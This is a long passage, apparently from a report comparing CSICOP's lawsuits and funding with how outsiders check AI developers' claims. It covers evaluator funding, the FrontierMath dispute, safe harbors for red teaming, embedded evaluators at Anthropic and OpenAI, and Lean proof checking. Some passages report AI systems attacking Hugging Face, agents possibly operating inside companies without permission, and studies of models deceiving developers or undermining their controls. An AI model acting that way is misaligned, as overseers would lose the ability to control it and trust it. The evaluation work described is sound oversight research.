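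Byrd argued that Randi had spoken as CSICOP's agent. At the trial in Baltimore, CSICOP relied on a long-standing rule that no member of its Executive Council could speak for it without permission from a majority of the others. Randi testified that he had neither sought nor received permission. Karr reported in the Center for Inquiry's *UFO 'Dogfight'* (1993) that on June 4, 1993, the jury found CSICOP not liable. The jury decided that some of Randi's statements were defamatory but awarded Byrd no damages.

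Geller's suit arose from a much milder remark. In April 1991 Randi told the *International Herald Tribune* that Geller had fooled scientists with the kind of tricks that used to appear on the backs of cereal boxes. Geller sued Randi and CSICOP for $15 million. In his original complaint he did not accuse CSICOP of anything specific, so he amended it to say that Randi might have been acting for CSICOP.

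CSICOP asked the court to end the case and to penalize Geller for bringing it. Geller's lawyers failed to answer by the agreed date in April 1992, and the court granted both requests as unopposed. In July 1993 it ordered Geller to pay $149,000 for CSICOP's legal costs. Judge Sentelle (1994) upheld the order in *geller appeals decision*, explaining that a local rule let the court treat an unanswered motion as conceded. Geller could therefore no longer argue that Randi had appeared to speak for CSICOP.

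Geller lost to CSICOP because his side missed a deadline, and the court did not weigh the evidence. Kurtz later wrote that Geller "was unable to prove his case", which is accurate but incomplete. A better-organized opponent could have made the case longer and more expensive.

Randi resigned from CSICOP in May 1991 so that people suing him would have less reason to name the Committee too. Frazier adds that CSICOP caused ill feelings because it had to insist that it could not be liable for what its Fellows said elsewhere. The Committee had benefited from Randi's fame for fifteen years, but its legal defense depended on showing that he did not speak for it. He had to raise money separately. "I'm in trouble folks. I need help," he wrote in an appeal that several skeptics' newsletters printed.

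### What the suits cost

By December 1994 CSICOP's total legal bill was well over $250,000, according to an editor's note published with the appeals ruling. Geller had not paid any of the $149,000. In March 1995 CSICOP announced a settlement. According to Karr's Center for Inquiry news column, *Academy Proposes Science Education Overhaul* (1995), Geller would pay $70,000 over three years, plus the first $50,000 of anything he recovered by suing his former lawyers. He also agreed to drop a suit in London against Prometheus and other skeptics.

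The court had found for CSICOP on every point it decided, but even the maximum of $120,000 was less than half of CSICOP's legal bill. Karr explained that Geller had placed his assets in trust before suing, and that CSICOP did not want to spend thousands more trying to reach them.

The suits also affected what skeptics published. Geller sued Prometheus over books by Randi and the physicist Victor Stenger, and over a passage in a book by Kurtz that drew on Randi's account. Kurtz says "we agreed to modify these passages." In a separate case in Miami, the court made Geller pay Prometheus $20,000 in legal fees. For a time, CSICOP's lawyers kept it from discussing the details of the cases publicly.

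Supporters made up much of the shortfall. Kurtz recalled that whenever someone brought a new suit, "contributions poured in", and Frazier thought that gifts to a Legal Defense Fund had saved CSICOP from financial ruin. Neither said how much any one case raised. The money did not always come in time. The December 1994 note included a request for donations because CSICOP still owed its lawyers nearly $15,000, some of it since May.

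Renier sued over press packages that accused her of fraud, Pendragon over a campaign that he said had lost him work, and Byrd and Geller over remarks in interviews or a speech. None of them sued over a published test. An organization that reports what it tested and what happened, without commenting on the claimant's character, gives a plaintiff fewer grounds to sue, though it can still expect to pay a lawyer before it can prove its case.

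### Who pays AI evaluators?

An AI watchdog would find it hard to rely on readers for money, as CSICOP did. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, launched the nonprofit AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026 to promote independent audits of AI companies. It had raised $7.5 million toward a goal of $13 million, which would support 14 people for two years, or about $460,000 per person per year. At that rate, all the Center for Inquiry's magazine revenue in 2024 would have paid for one and a half people for a year, before the cost of producing the magazines.

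Most existing evaluators therefore depend on larger funders. METR, a nonprofit that measures how well AI models can work on their own, received about $17 million in 2024 through the Audacious Project, which gathers money from wealthy donors. METR has said it did not accept payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though they gave it free access to models and computing credits. This support is worth money, and a developer can withdraw it. Governments also pay for testing. Britain announced an initial £100 million in 2023 for the task force that became its AI Security Institute.

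Foundation money can also create conflicts of interest. Coefficient Giving, known until November 2025 as Open Philanthropy, has been a major funder of AI safety work, including that of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the abilities of AI models. Most of its money has come from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, and his wife, Cari Tuna. The investment is not evidence that he influenced anyone's findings, but a watchdog with such a donor would have to disclose it whenever it reported on Anthropic or its competitors.

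AVERI's donors include current and former employees of frontier developers, but not their executives. These donors may know better than anyone what needs checking, but they may also own shares in a company under examination or in its rival. Few of CSICOP's 35,000 subscribers probably stood to make money from the outcome of a test.

### OpenAI and FrontierMath

The best-known dispute about an AI evaluator's funding concerned FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult, unpublished mathematics problems. Epoch AI introduced it in November 2024, after more than sixty mathematicians helped write the problems. The first versions of its paper did not mention OpenAI. On December 20, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had achieved a record score on the benchmark. The same day, Epoch added a note to the paper thanking OpenAI for its support.

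In January 2025 a contractor for Epoch complained on the website LessWrong that many of the mathematicians had not known about OpenAI's involvement. Carina Hong, a doctoral student at Stanford, said six contributors had told her they did not know OpenAI would have exclusive access to the benchmark. Most were unsure they would have taken part if they had known.

Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, admitted that Epoch had made a mistake. He said the contract had barred Epoch from disclosing the partnership until around the time o3 launched, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. He also said that OpenAI had access to a large share of the problems and solutions, and had agreed verbally not to train its models on them.

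Epoch then published a fuller account. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. Epoch was preparing a set of 50 whose solutions OpenAI would not receive, to check whether a model did equally well on problems its developer had not been able to study. Epoch also promised to be more open about such arrangements in future.

No evidence emerged that OpenAI had trained o3 on the problems. But most readers in December could not allow for the possibility, because they did not know that OpenAI had paid for the test and had its answers. The investigators in Benveniste's laboratory had told readers about the homeopathic company's payments without having to prove that the money had changed the results.

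Writing hundreds of original problems is useful but expensive work, and a developer's money can pay for it. A watchdog that accepted the money could insist on a contract letting it disclose the payment from the first day, publish whatever it found and keep the problems' answers private. If the developer refused any of these terms, the watchdog would do better to decline. This is an inference from one dispute, but Epoch's own explanation supports disclosing the payment from the start.

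### Subpoenas

An AI company can burden its critics without suing them. In 2025 OpenAI was defending itself against a lawsuit by Elon Musk, who objected to its plan to give investors a larger role in the company. According to NBC News, OpenAI's lawyers subpoenaed documents from at least seven nonprofits that had criticized the plan, including small groups such as Encode and the Midas Project.

Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, said a sheriff's deputy had come to his home with a subpoena one evening in August. The subpoena covered private messages about a California AI safety bill, among other things. Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, said OpenAI had asked for extensive information about the group's funding and communications. Both organizations denied that Musk was paying them.

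Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had filed a brief supporting part of Musk's case and that it was reasonable to ask who was behind the company's critics. A party to a lawsuit may legitimately want to know whether its opponent is paying for apparently independent attacks. The request for messages about legislation is harder to justify on that ground. Some people at OpenAI were uneasy too, including Joshua Achiam, its head of mission alignment, who wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great."

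A small organization needs lawyers and weeks of staff time to answer a subpoena, even if it has done nothing wrong. The subpoena may also put confidential sources at risk, such as employees who have described a faulty test. A watchdog should therefore publish its donor list, which would answer one likely question in advance, and decide before it starts work which records it needs to keep.

### Testing without permission

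CSICOP's investigators could watch Geller bend a spoon without agreeing to a contract, but anyone who tests a commercial AI model has to accept the developer's terms of service. These terms commonly forbid users to get around the model's safeguards, but a researcher has to try this to find out whether the safeguards work. The developer can close the researcher's account and may be able to sue.

Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues proposed a remedy in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024). Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. They asked developers for a legal promise not to sue people who did research in good faith and followed set rules for reporting their findings, and a technical promise not to suspend those people's accounts. Independent reviewers or an appeals process would separate researchers from people who only claimed to be researchers.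 More than 300 people signed an open letter in support.

Researchers also asked the US Copyright Office for an exemption from the law against bypassing digital locks, so that they could test AI models for bias and other faults. The office refused in October 2024 because it found that the researchers' difficulties came mainly from the companies' control of their own platforms, which an exemption would not change.

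In January 2026 HackerOne, a company that runs programs for reporting security flaws, introduced a standard safe harbor for AI research that its customers can adopt. Customers that adopt it authorize good-faith testing and promise not to take legal action over it. Researchers then don't have to negotiate their own agreements, but they are protected only when they test the systems of companies that have adopted the safe harbor.

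A safe harbor of this kind covers testing a model. It would not have helped Merrell or Randi, whose trouble came from what they said in public, so a watchdog would also need insurance against libel claims. Such insurance may be hard to get once a dispute has begun. Johnston said that insurers refused to cover the Midas Project after OpenAI's subpoena became public. CSICOP did not advise its local groups to consider libel insurance until after Renier and Pendragon had gone to court. An AI watchdog should buy a policy before publishing its first report, and the policy should cover its volunteers and advisers as well as the organization.

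## Who already checks AI developers' claims, and on whose terms?

Government institutes, nonprofits, private firms and university researchers already check some of what AI developers say. What they can publish depends largely on what the developer lets them see or use. They can usually report their results freely if they need only the public product, but they have to accept the developer's conditions to get access to an unreleased model, internal records or staff.

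Until recently, developers mostly invited outsiders to test a model shortly before its release. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, OpenAI said it had worked this way on its o3 model with the British and American government institutes and with private groups such as METR and Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers. It gave them early versions of the model as well as the final candidates. Apollo Research still does such work, and in July 2026 OpenAI released the group's findings on deception and sabotage by its GPT-5.6 Sol model.

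OpenAI also required evaluators to get its written approval before publishing, according to the contract extracts in its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). Even the terms of the contract were confidential. OpenAI said it reviewed reports for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but this review allowed the company to hold up a report about itself over a disputed fact.

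Governments have had to ask for access too. Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test unreleased models under voluntary agreements with developers. Public funding protects them from the companies' financial influence but exposes them to politics. The American body was called the AI Safety Institute until the Trump administration dropped "safety" from its name in 2025. In April 2026, Transformer's newsletter issue *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reported that the American body was about to get a new director.

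Other organizations rely on public models and documents. Epoch AI runs benchmarks, as does Artificial Analysis, a firm that sells AI comparisons to businesses. AVERI promotes audits but does not aim to perform them. The Future of Life Institute grades companies in its AI Safety Index. The table's entries for METR and Apollo describe agreements from autumn 2026.

| Checker | Who grants access? | Who pays? | Who decides what to publish? | Who can redact? |
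|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | The developer | Donors; developers supply free model use | METR | The developer, for sensitive non-public information |
| Apollo Research | The developer | Grants and Apollo's own products | Apollo | The developer, for confidential information |
| UK AI Security Institute | The developer, voluntarily | British government | The institute | Terms mostly undisclosed |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | The developer, voluntarily | US government | The center | Terms mostly undisclosed |
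| Epoch AI | Nobody, for public models | Donors and commissions | Epoch | Nobody, unless Epoch agrees otherwise by contract |
| Artificial Analysis | Nobody, for public models | Business customers | The firm | Nobody |
| AVERI | Nobody | Donors | AVERI | Nobody |
| Future of Life Institute | Nobody, though companies can answer its survey | Donors | The institute | Nobody |

### Six evaluators inside Anthropic

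Testing a finished model misses a lot, even if the developer censors nothing. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) cited an incident in which OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo argued that final tests could not have caught the problem because it arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on how well a company monitors its models and how it responds to warnings. Apollo proposed embedded assessors, outside evaluators whose staff work inside a developer under an agreed scope. Apollo wanted to do this work itself, so it had an interest in the conclusion.

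In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised a team of independent evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR had begun working under this arrangement. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* reports that the six have company equipment and desks and can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk assessors do. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require METR to remove material in certain predefined categories of sensitive information, and it decides whether a given fact belongs in one of them.

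Anthropic justifies the arrangement by saying that it can't publish all its evidence, because some of it would help malicious users or competitors. It therefore shows the evidence to evaluators, who publish their conclusions and as much of the evidence as they can. Anthropic also said that evaluators should not own shares in the company they examine. Its other evaluators, including the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, have less access and narrower rights to publish.

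METR had already shown that it would contradict Anthropic. In May 2026 it reviewed part of a report in which Anthropic argued that its models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research, and found that the report did not adequately support this claim (METR 2026). Anthropic had relied on a survey of its own staff that had too few respondents and badly framed questions, and it had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because other evidence, including its own tests, supported that conclusion. In the Mars dispute, Kurtz and his colleagues could also have separated the question of whether a claim was true from whether the evidence offered for it was adequate.

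The next assessment was much more thorough. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a news site's summary, reports that it took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people eleven weeks and included about fifteen staff interviews. METR used the access to estimate how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

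METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could still state its main conclusions, and it included a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

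The redactions may well have been justified, and METR was open about them. But readers can't check the evidence themselves, so they have to trust METR's judgment in place of Anthropic's. METR is a better source than Geller was for the story of the bending ring, since it gains nothing obvious from the answer. METR also wrote that Anthropic had the right to redact "any non-public information", which is broader than the categories announced in October. The work began in August, so older terms may explain the difference.

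In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) answered no, arguing that METR had too few staff and too many personal connections to Anthropic, and that Anthropic could withdraw any authority METR had. METR had disclosed that some of its employees had strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it shared a building with some of those people. Gyges thought METR would probably have to step aside under the rules for accountants.

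METR guards well against financial influence by refusing donations even from employees of frontier developers. This policy does not address friendship, which is harder to write a rule about. CSICOP had a similar problem with its magicians' professional loyalties.

Gyges's point about authority is the strongest. Anthropic has compared METR's staff with bank examiners, who work inside the banks they supervise. But bank examiners have a legal right to be there, and the bank can't make them leave.

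### OpenAI's four assessors

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also promised employee-like access in September. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organizations, each with its own task.

Apollo Research has the largest team whose size has been published. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people working at OpenAI for four months to find out whether models try to undermine the controls on them or on their successors. METR will set its own priorities within agreed limits and look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model earns rewards for successful answers. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will judge how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception and manipulation.

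Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, has a different role. It will share its work mainly with OpenAI's own researchers and publish some findings. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) thought this arrangement looked much like contract work. He also relayed a press report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined. A company that may sell itself to a developer can still do excellent technical work, but readers would want to know about OpenAI's reported interest before relying on Goodfire's conclusions.

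Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of the pilot in unusual detail. Transluce's staff start in early December and stay for six weeks. They can use a few models, including at least one that OpenAI keeps for internal use, and read the models' raw chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. They can also study some internal tests and a large number of transcripts. OpenAI covers the computing costs but doesn't pay Transluce, and it must approve each member of the team. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what it got.

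Transluce controls the text of its final report, but OpenAI sees the report first and can request the removal of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce is not allowed to publish any results about internal-only models, which other outsiders have no way to test. It will give the full version to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

Under its agreement, Apollo can't publish what an OpenAI employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the findings. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable.

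The terms are better than those of 2025, when OpenAI could withhold approval from an entire report, but they fall well short of Altman's promise. Transluce wrote that its access was "not comparable" to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees. She thought such conversations mattered because employees "help you find your blind spots." Apollo has a list of pre-approved contacts and must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with someone who is not on it. None of the assessors can read the company's internal messages on Slack.

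OpenAI replied that no standards yet existed for embedded assessments, that it expected to deepen the relationships, and that assessors could ask to speak to other employees. Even if all of this is true, an employee who knows about a faulty safety test is less likely to mention it if the company will hear about the conversation first.

Apollo and Transluce can tell readers about the limits on their work. Epoch's contract with OpenAI, by contrast, kept it from disclosing who had paid for FrontierMath. A reader who knows that an evaluator asked for a document and did not get it can at least give the evaluator's conclusions less weight.

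### What evaluators give up to stay welcome

METR has been frank about how its dependence on developers affects its work. Early in 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models and gave it confidential information about how the companies used and monitored them. METR wanted to know whether AI agents inside a company could start operating without anyone's knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly could do so on a small scale, but could not make such an operation very hard to stop.

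The companies had no right to approve the public version, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. But until a company approved the release of its confidential information, it could withdraw without METR telling anyone. If companies with bad results had used this option, the published findings would have made the industry look better than it was. Benveniste's laboratory had a similar problem when it played down the experiments that didn't work.

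METR also acknowledged that it needed good working relationships with the companies. It challenged relatively few redactions, tried not to invite comparisons between companies, and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant". Any careful author would drop a claim that can't be defended, but avoiding comparisons hurts the public more, because customers choosing a product and lawmakers deciding which company needs attention have to compare companies.

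Truzzi might have accepted some of this as something a referee has to put up with. But the companies can find another referee more easily than METR can find another frontier developer to evaluate.

### Checking without permission

Other testers forgo inside access so that they stay free to publish. Artificial Analysis runs the same tests on many companies' models and publishes the scores side by side. Its founders said on the podcast *Latent Space* that they also use accounts the developers can't trace to Artificial Analysis, in case a company gives a known tester better service.

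Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, have criticized exaggerated claims about AI for years in a newsletter and a book, both called *AI Snake Oil*. In a 2023 study, they collected evidence that nearly 300 papers in 17 scientific fields were affected by "leakage", in which a model has information during a test that it should not have. They worked from published research, so they needed no company's permission. They also argue that AI is a "normal technology" that will change society gradually. Readers who expect much faster change may distrust their criticism of particular claims, as believers distrusted the humanists at CSICOP.

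An earlier venture, described in *IEEE Spectrum*, rated public figures' expertise in AI. Such ratings could expose someone like Al Seckel, whom CSICOP's magazine wrongly called a physicist. But this means judging people, and Randi and several local skeptics were sued over remarks about people. A real expert can also be wrong about a particular model.

Public scorecards rate AI companies. The Future of Life Institute gathers public documents and survey answers for its AI Safety Index, and a panel of experts grades each developer. In July 2025 Anthropic got the best overall grade, a C+. Researchers at Stanford and other universities publish the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies out of 100 on what they disclose. The average rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025, partly because the researchers had changed the questions.

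Scorecards are quick to read and make companies easy to compare, though METR tried to avoid such comparisons. They are less useful for checking whether a claim is true. OpenAI's survey answer about o3 establishes that outsiders tested the model, but it gives little information about whether they had enough time or what they would have liked to publish. A company can also raise its score by writing better documents without changing its models.

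Signed statements require even less of their organizers and signers. On November 18, 2026, a statement organized by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company." The organizers objected that Anthropic warned about self-improving AI while racing to build it, and that in February it had dropped its commitment to pause development unilaterally if necessary. The Next Web reported that the signers included Nobel and Turing Award winners and that the statement came out shortly before Anthropic was due to sell shares to the public. The organizers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

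Like "Objections to Astrology", the statement relied on its signers' prestige. It has a firmer basis in one respect, because anyone can check whether Anthropic changed its policy. But "safe" has no agreed test, and the signers probably meant different things by it, since they ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster. One signer was Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, whose index had ranked Anthropic first. The two judgments are compatible if every company is unsafe, but a reader who saw only one would be misled.

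### What the law requires

The European Union comes closest to requiring outside assessment. Its AI Act makes providers of the most powerful general-purpose models assess and reduce serious risks, and a code of practice from July 2025 sets out one way to comply. Companies that accept the code's safety chapter agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their models. They can skip this testing if the model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the process, or if they looked for a qualified evaluator and found none.

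The code also covers uninvited researchers. Signatories promise to give a suitable number of outside evaluators free access to released models, and not to retaliate against those who test responsibly and follow the disclosure rules. These promises are close to the safe harbor that Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed. But the companies choose which applicants to admit, and signing is voluntary. Meta refused to sign in 2025, although it still has to comply with the Act in some other way.

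California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish their safety policies. When they release a new frontier model, they must also disclose how involved outside evaluators were in assessing its catastrophic risks, though they can comply by reporting that none were involved. Legislators removed a requirement for independent audits before passing the bill. They kept a ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so the state has a reason to care whether a safety claim is accurate.

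Amodei has called for stronger legislation. The plan in his November 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* includes compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories and a government power to block dangerous training. Anthropic also aims to propose by December 15 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including how to fund them and keep them independent.

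A developer that helps design its own inspection will attract suspicion. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies shape the rules to suit themselves. Supporters of regulation have also doubted Anthropic's drafting. A bill that leaked from the company in the autumn would have overridden a good deal of state law, and Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that he did not think it was clearly better than no bill at all.

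### Would a mandate make a watchdog redundant?

Under a strong law, evaluators with a legal right of entry could do some of this work. They could read records that no volunteer will ever see, and they wouldn't need to let companies withdraw quietly. If Congress passed something like Amodei's plan, a private group would waste its money trying to repeat the same inspections from outside.

But these laws and proposals deal mainly with severe risks. They would not require anyone to check whether a model can do a day's programming unaided, or whether a chatbot is as good at diagnosis as its maker suggests in advertisements. Much of the evidence would also stay private. Under the European code, a company sends its full safety report to the EU's AI Office and publishes a summary only if publication helps assess or reduce the risks.

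Compulsory inspection can fail as well. The accounting firm EY audited Wirecard, a German payments company, for about a decade. Reporters at the *Financial Times* and investors who had bet against the shares raised doubts for years before Wirecard admitted, in June 2020, that €1.9 billion probably did not exist. Germany's financial regulator had filed a criminal complaint against two of the reporters. The reporters and investors had no official role, and they worked largely from documents and sources that the auditors could have pursued.

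An AI watchdog could do a similar job alongside official inspectors, and ask whether the inspectors were doing theirs. It would need to be independent enough to survive being unpopular with both the companies and the government.

### The work that is left

A new watchdog would have a smaller gap to fill today than a few years ago. Epoch and Artificial Analysis already measure public models, METR and Apollo have access that a new group could not expect, and newsletter writers critique most major announcements within days. A watchdog that only ran more benchmarks would add little.

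None of these groups has the regular job of following important claims from the announcement to a verdict. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing for herself, explains part of the difficulty in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). She argued that the science did not yet support talk of "verifying" and "auditing", because companies do not make structured, standardized safety claims that someone could cleanly confirm or refute. If a chief executive calls a new model "our safest yet", an evaluator first has to find out what that means.

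Even a watchdog without inside access could ask the company to restate such a claim in a form that evidence could count against, then publish the company's answer or refusal. It could do the same for capability claims, which the embedded assessors mostly don't check.

It could also compare companies. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, complained in October that evaluators' inconsistent methods made their results hard to compare. METR has a reason to avoid ranking the companies that give it access, and the existing scorecards mostly grade policies and disclosure. A group with no access to lose could compare METR's, Apollo's and Transluce's reports and point out where one developer allowed a test that another refused. Transluce has promised to publish its rejected requests, so some of this material should be available early in 2027.

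## Which AI claims can an outsider check without the developer's help?

Outsiders can check some AI claims completely and others hardly at all, depending on how much of the evidence they can get. Anyone with the right training can look for mistakes in a mathematical proof that a company publishes. When a company reports a coding test score for a chatbot it sells, any customer can rerun the test. But nobody outside the company can test an unreleased model without its permission, and checking a claim about the speed of its research requires records that it keeps private.

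| Where the evidence is | Example of a claim | What an outsider can do |
|---|---|---|
| Published output | "Our model proved this theorem" | Check the proof |
| The public product | "Our model passes 65% of these tasks" | Run the test again |
| An unreleased model | "Our next model refuses to help with weapons" | Ask for access, or wait for the release |
| Internal records | "AI has doubled the speed of our research" | Compare public documents and listen to insiders |

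A single announcement can include claims of all these kinds. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model that solve or make progress on 372 problems. The proofs are public. But OpenAI also said it had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), which would mean the model solved or made progress on about 9 percent of them. OpenAI estimated that each result took as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, its premium chatbot service, as Chen (2026) reported in *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*. Nobody can confirm the number of problems attempted or the computing estimate by reading the manuscripts.

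### Checking a published proof

OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts a day after releasing them. A sign error had spoiled the argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Three in 722 is a low rate, but it includes only errors found within a day.

About 45 percent of the manuscripts came with code in Lean, a programming language for writing mathematics so precisely that a computer can check it. A Lean proof contains the definitions, the theorem and every step of the argument. A small program called the kernel accepts a step only if it follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. De Moura (2026), the language's creator, stressed in the talk *Lean* that other people can export a proof and check it independently. They don't have to trust whoever wrote it,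 whether that was a professor or a machine.

Checking proofs in Lean helps outsiders greatly, because no mathematician can personally verify every result they use, which the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls a "trust bottleneck". Taylor's *Lean for the working mathematician* (2026) gives instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can follow to verify their own papers.

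The kernel confirms that a proof establishes the statement written in the code, but a person still has to confirm that this statement is the theorem in the paper. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean for mathematicians, gives an example. Under Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is 3 or more. Someone who writes this in Lean for all "natural numbers" has made a mistake, because Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

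A mistake that makes the statement in the code false would soon come to light, since nobody could prove it. The worse case is code that states something true but easier to prove than the intended theorem, because Lean will accept the proof. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* calls such a result "true and off target".

Of the 290 theorems in OpenAI's release that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main result, let alone prove it. One manuscript offers a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never said that the code covered every main theorem, but a reader who saw "comes with Lean code" could easily have assumed it did.

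Even an expert may struggle to check a long formal statement. The AI company Axiom has produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetries. The statement depends on definitions that take up about 5,600 lines of code. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases on the list. He thought the strongest evidence for the statement being right was that Axiom's system had managed to prove it.

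AI systems may also write the formal statement. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) explains that Axiom's tool takes a problem in ordinary language, translates it into Lean and develops a proof, which a separate checker verifies. In such cases, a watchdog's limited time would be best spent checking the translation.

As a routine check, a watchdog can search the code of a Lean proof for two things. One is the word "sorry", which a programmer can type in place of a missing proof, and anything that depends on it remains unproved. The other is a set of commands that hand part of the checking to other software, which readers then have to trust as well. Lean's developers also had to deal with a bug in its kernel in the summer of 2026, so it is worth checking an important proof with more than one program.

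An outsider also needs a computer that can run the code. Anthropic asked Xena's author to look at its 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. His computer ran out of memory, and he told the company that he could make no claims about the proof until he had seen the code compile. Anthropic then gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the code compiled. Checking the proof required nobody's permission in principle, but it took a computer that few private watchdogs own.

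### The Erdős problems

A proof checker can't determine whether a result is new. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice president, wrote on social media that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven more. Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician, left behind hundreds of open questions, which Thomas Bloom tracks on a website. Bloom called the post "a dramatic misrepresentation", and Weil deleted it. The site listed a problem as open if Bloom did not know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found published papers that already contained the answers.

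The proofs in those papers could all have been correct, and Lean would have accepted them. The person who corrected the claim knew the literature and needed no access to OpenAI or its model. GPT-5 had usefully found papers that a specialist had missed, but finding them is a different capability from solving an open problem.

A watchdog that had learned from Weil's post to dismiss announcements that AI had solved Erdős problems would have been wrong within seven months. Lean's timeline records that in May 2026 Google DeepMind announced autonomous proofs of nine Erdős problems. The same month, OpenAI announced that a forthcoming model had solved the planar unit distance problem, also posed by Erdős.

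It is also hard to tell from a proof how much people contributed. The mathematicians Boris Alexeev and Dustin Mixon resolved an Erdős problem that carried a $1,000 prize and used ChatGPT to write the Lean proof. The finished code would look much the same if the model had worked alone. When a developer says that a system solved a problem "autonomously", an outsider can confirm the solution but needs the record of prompts and failed attempts to confirm that the system worked without human help.

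### Repeating a benchmark score

Suppose a developer reports that its public model passes 65 percent of the tasks on a coding benchmark, and a watchdog tests the model on 200 of them and also gets 65 percent. The standard error, the measure used earlier to judge the Mars results, is √(0.65 × 0.35 / 200), or about 3.4 percentage points. The 95 percent margin is 1.96 times that, or about 6.6 points either way, so the watchdog could say only that the model's long-run pass rate on such tasks is probably between about 58 and 72 percent.

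Halving the margin of error takes four times as many tasks, and getting it down to two points would take about 2,200. If the developer's own figure also came from only 200 tasks, and the two tests used different tasks from the same pool, chance could easily explain a score of 60 percent in one and 65 percent in the other. A watchdog can make a more precise comparison if the developer publishes its results for each task, because the watchdog can then run the same tasks and see where the results differ.

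The margin of error covers only chance. Two honest testers can still get quite different scores from the same model, because a score also depends on how the tester words the prompt, which tools the model can use, how many attempts it gets and how long it can reason before answering. Many developers sell longer reasoning as a higher "effort" setting, which costs more.

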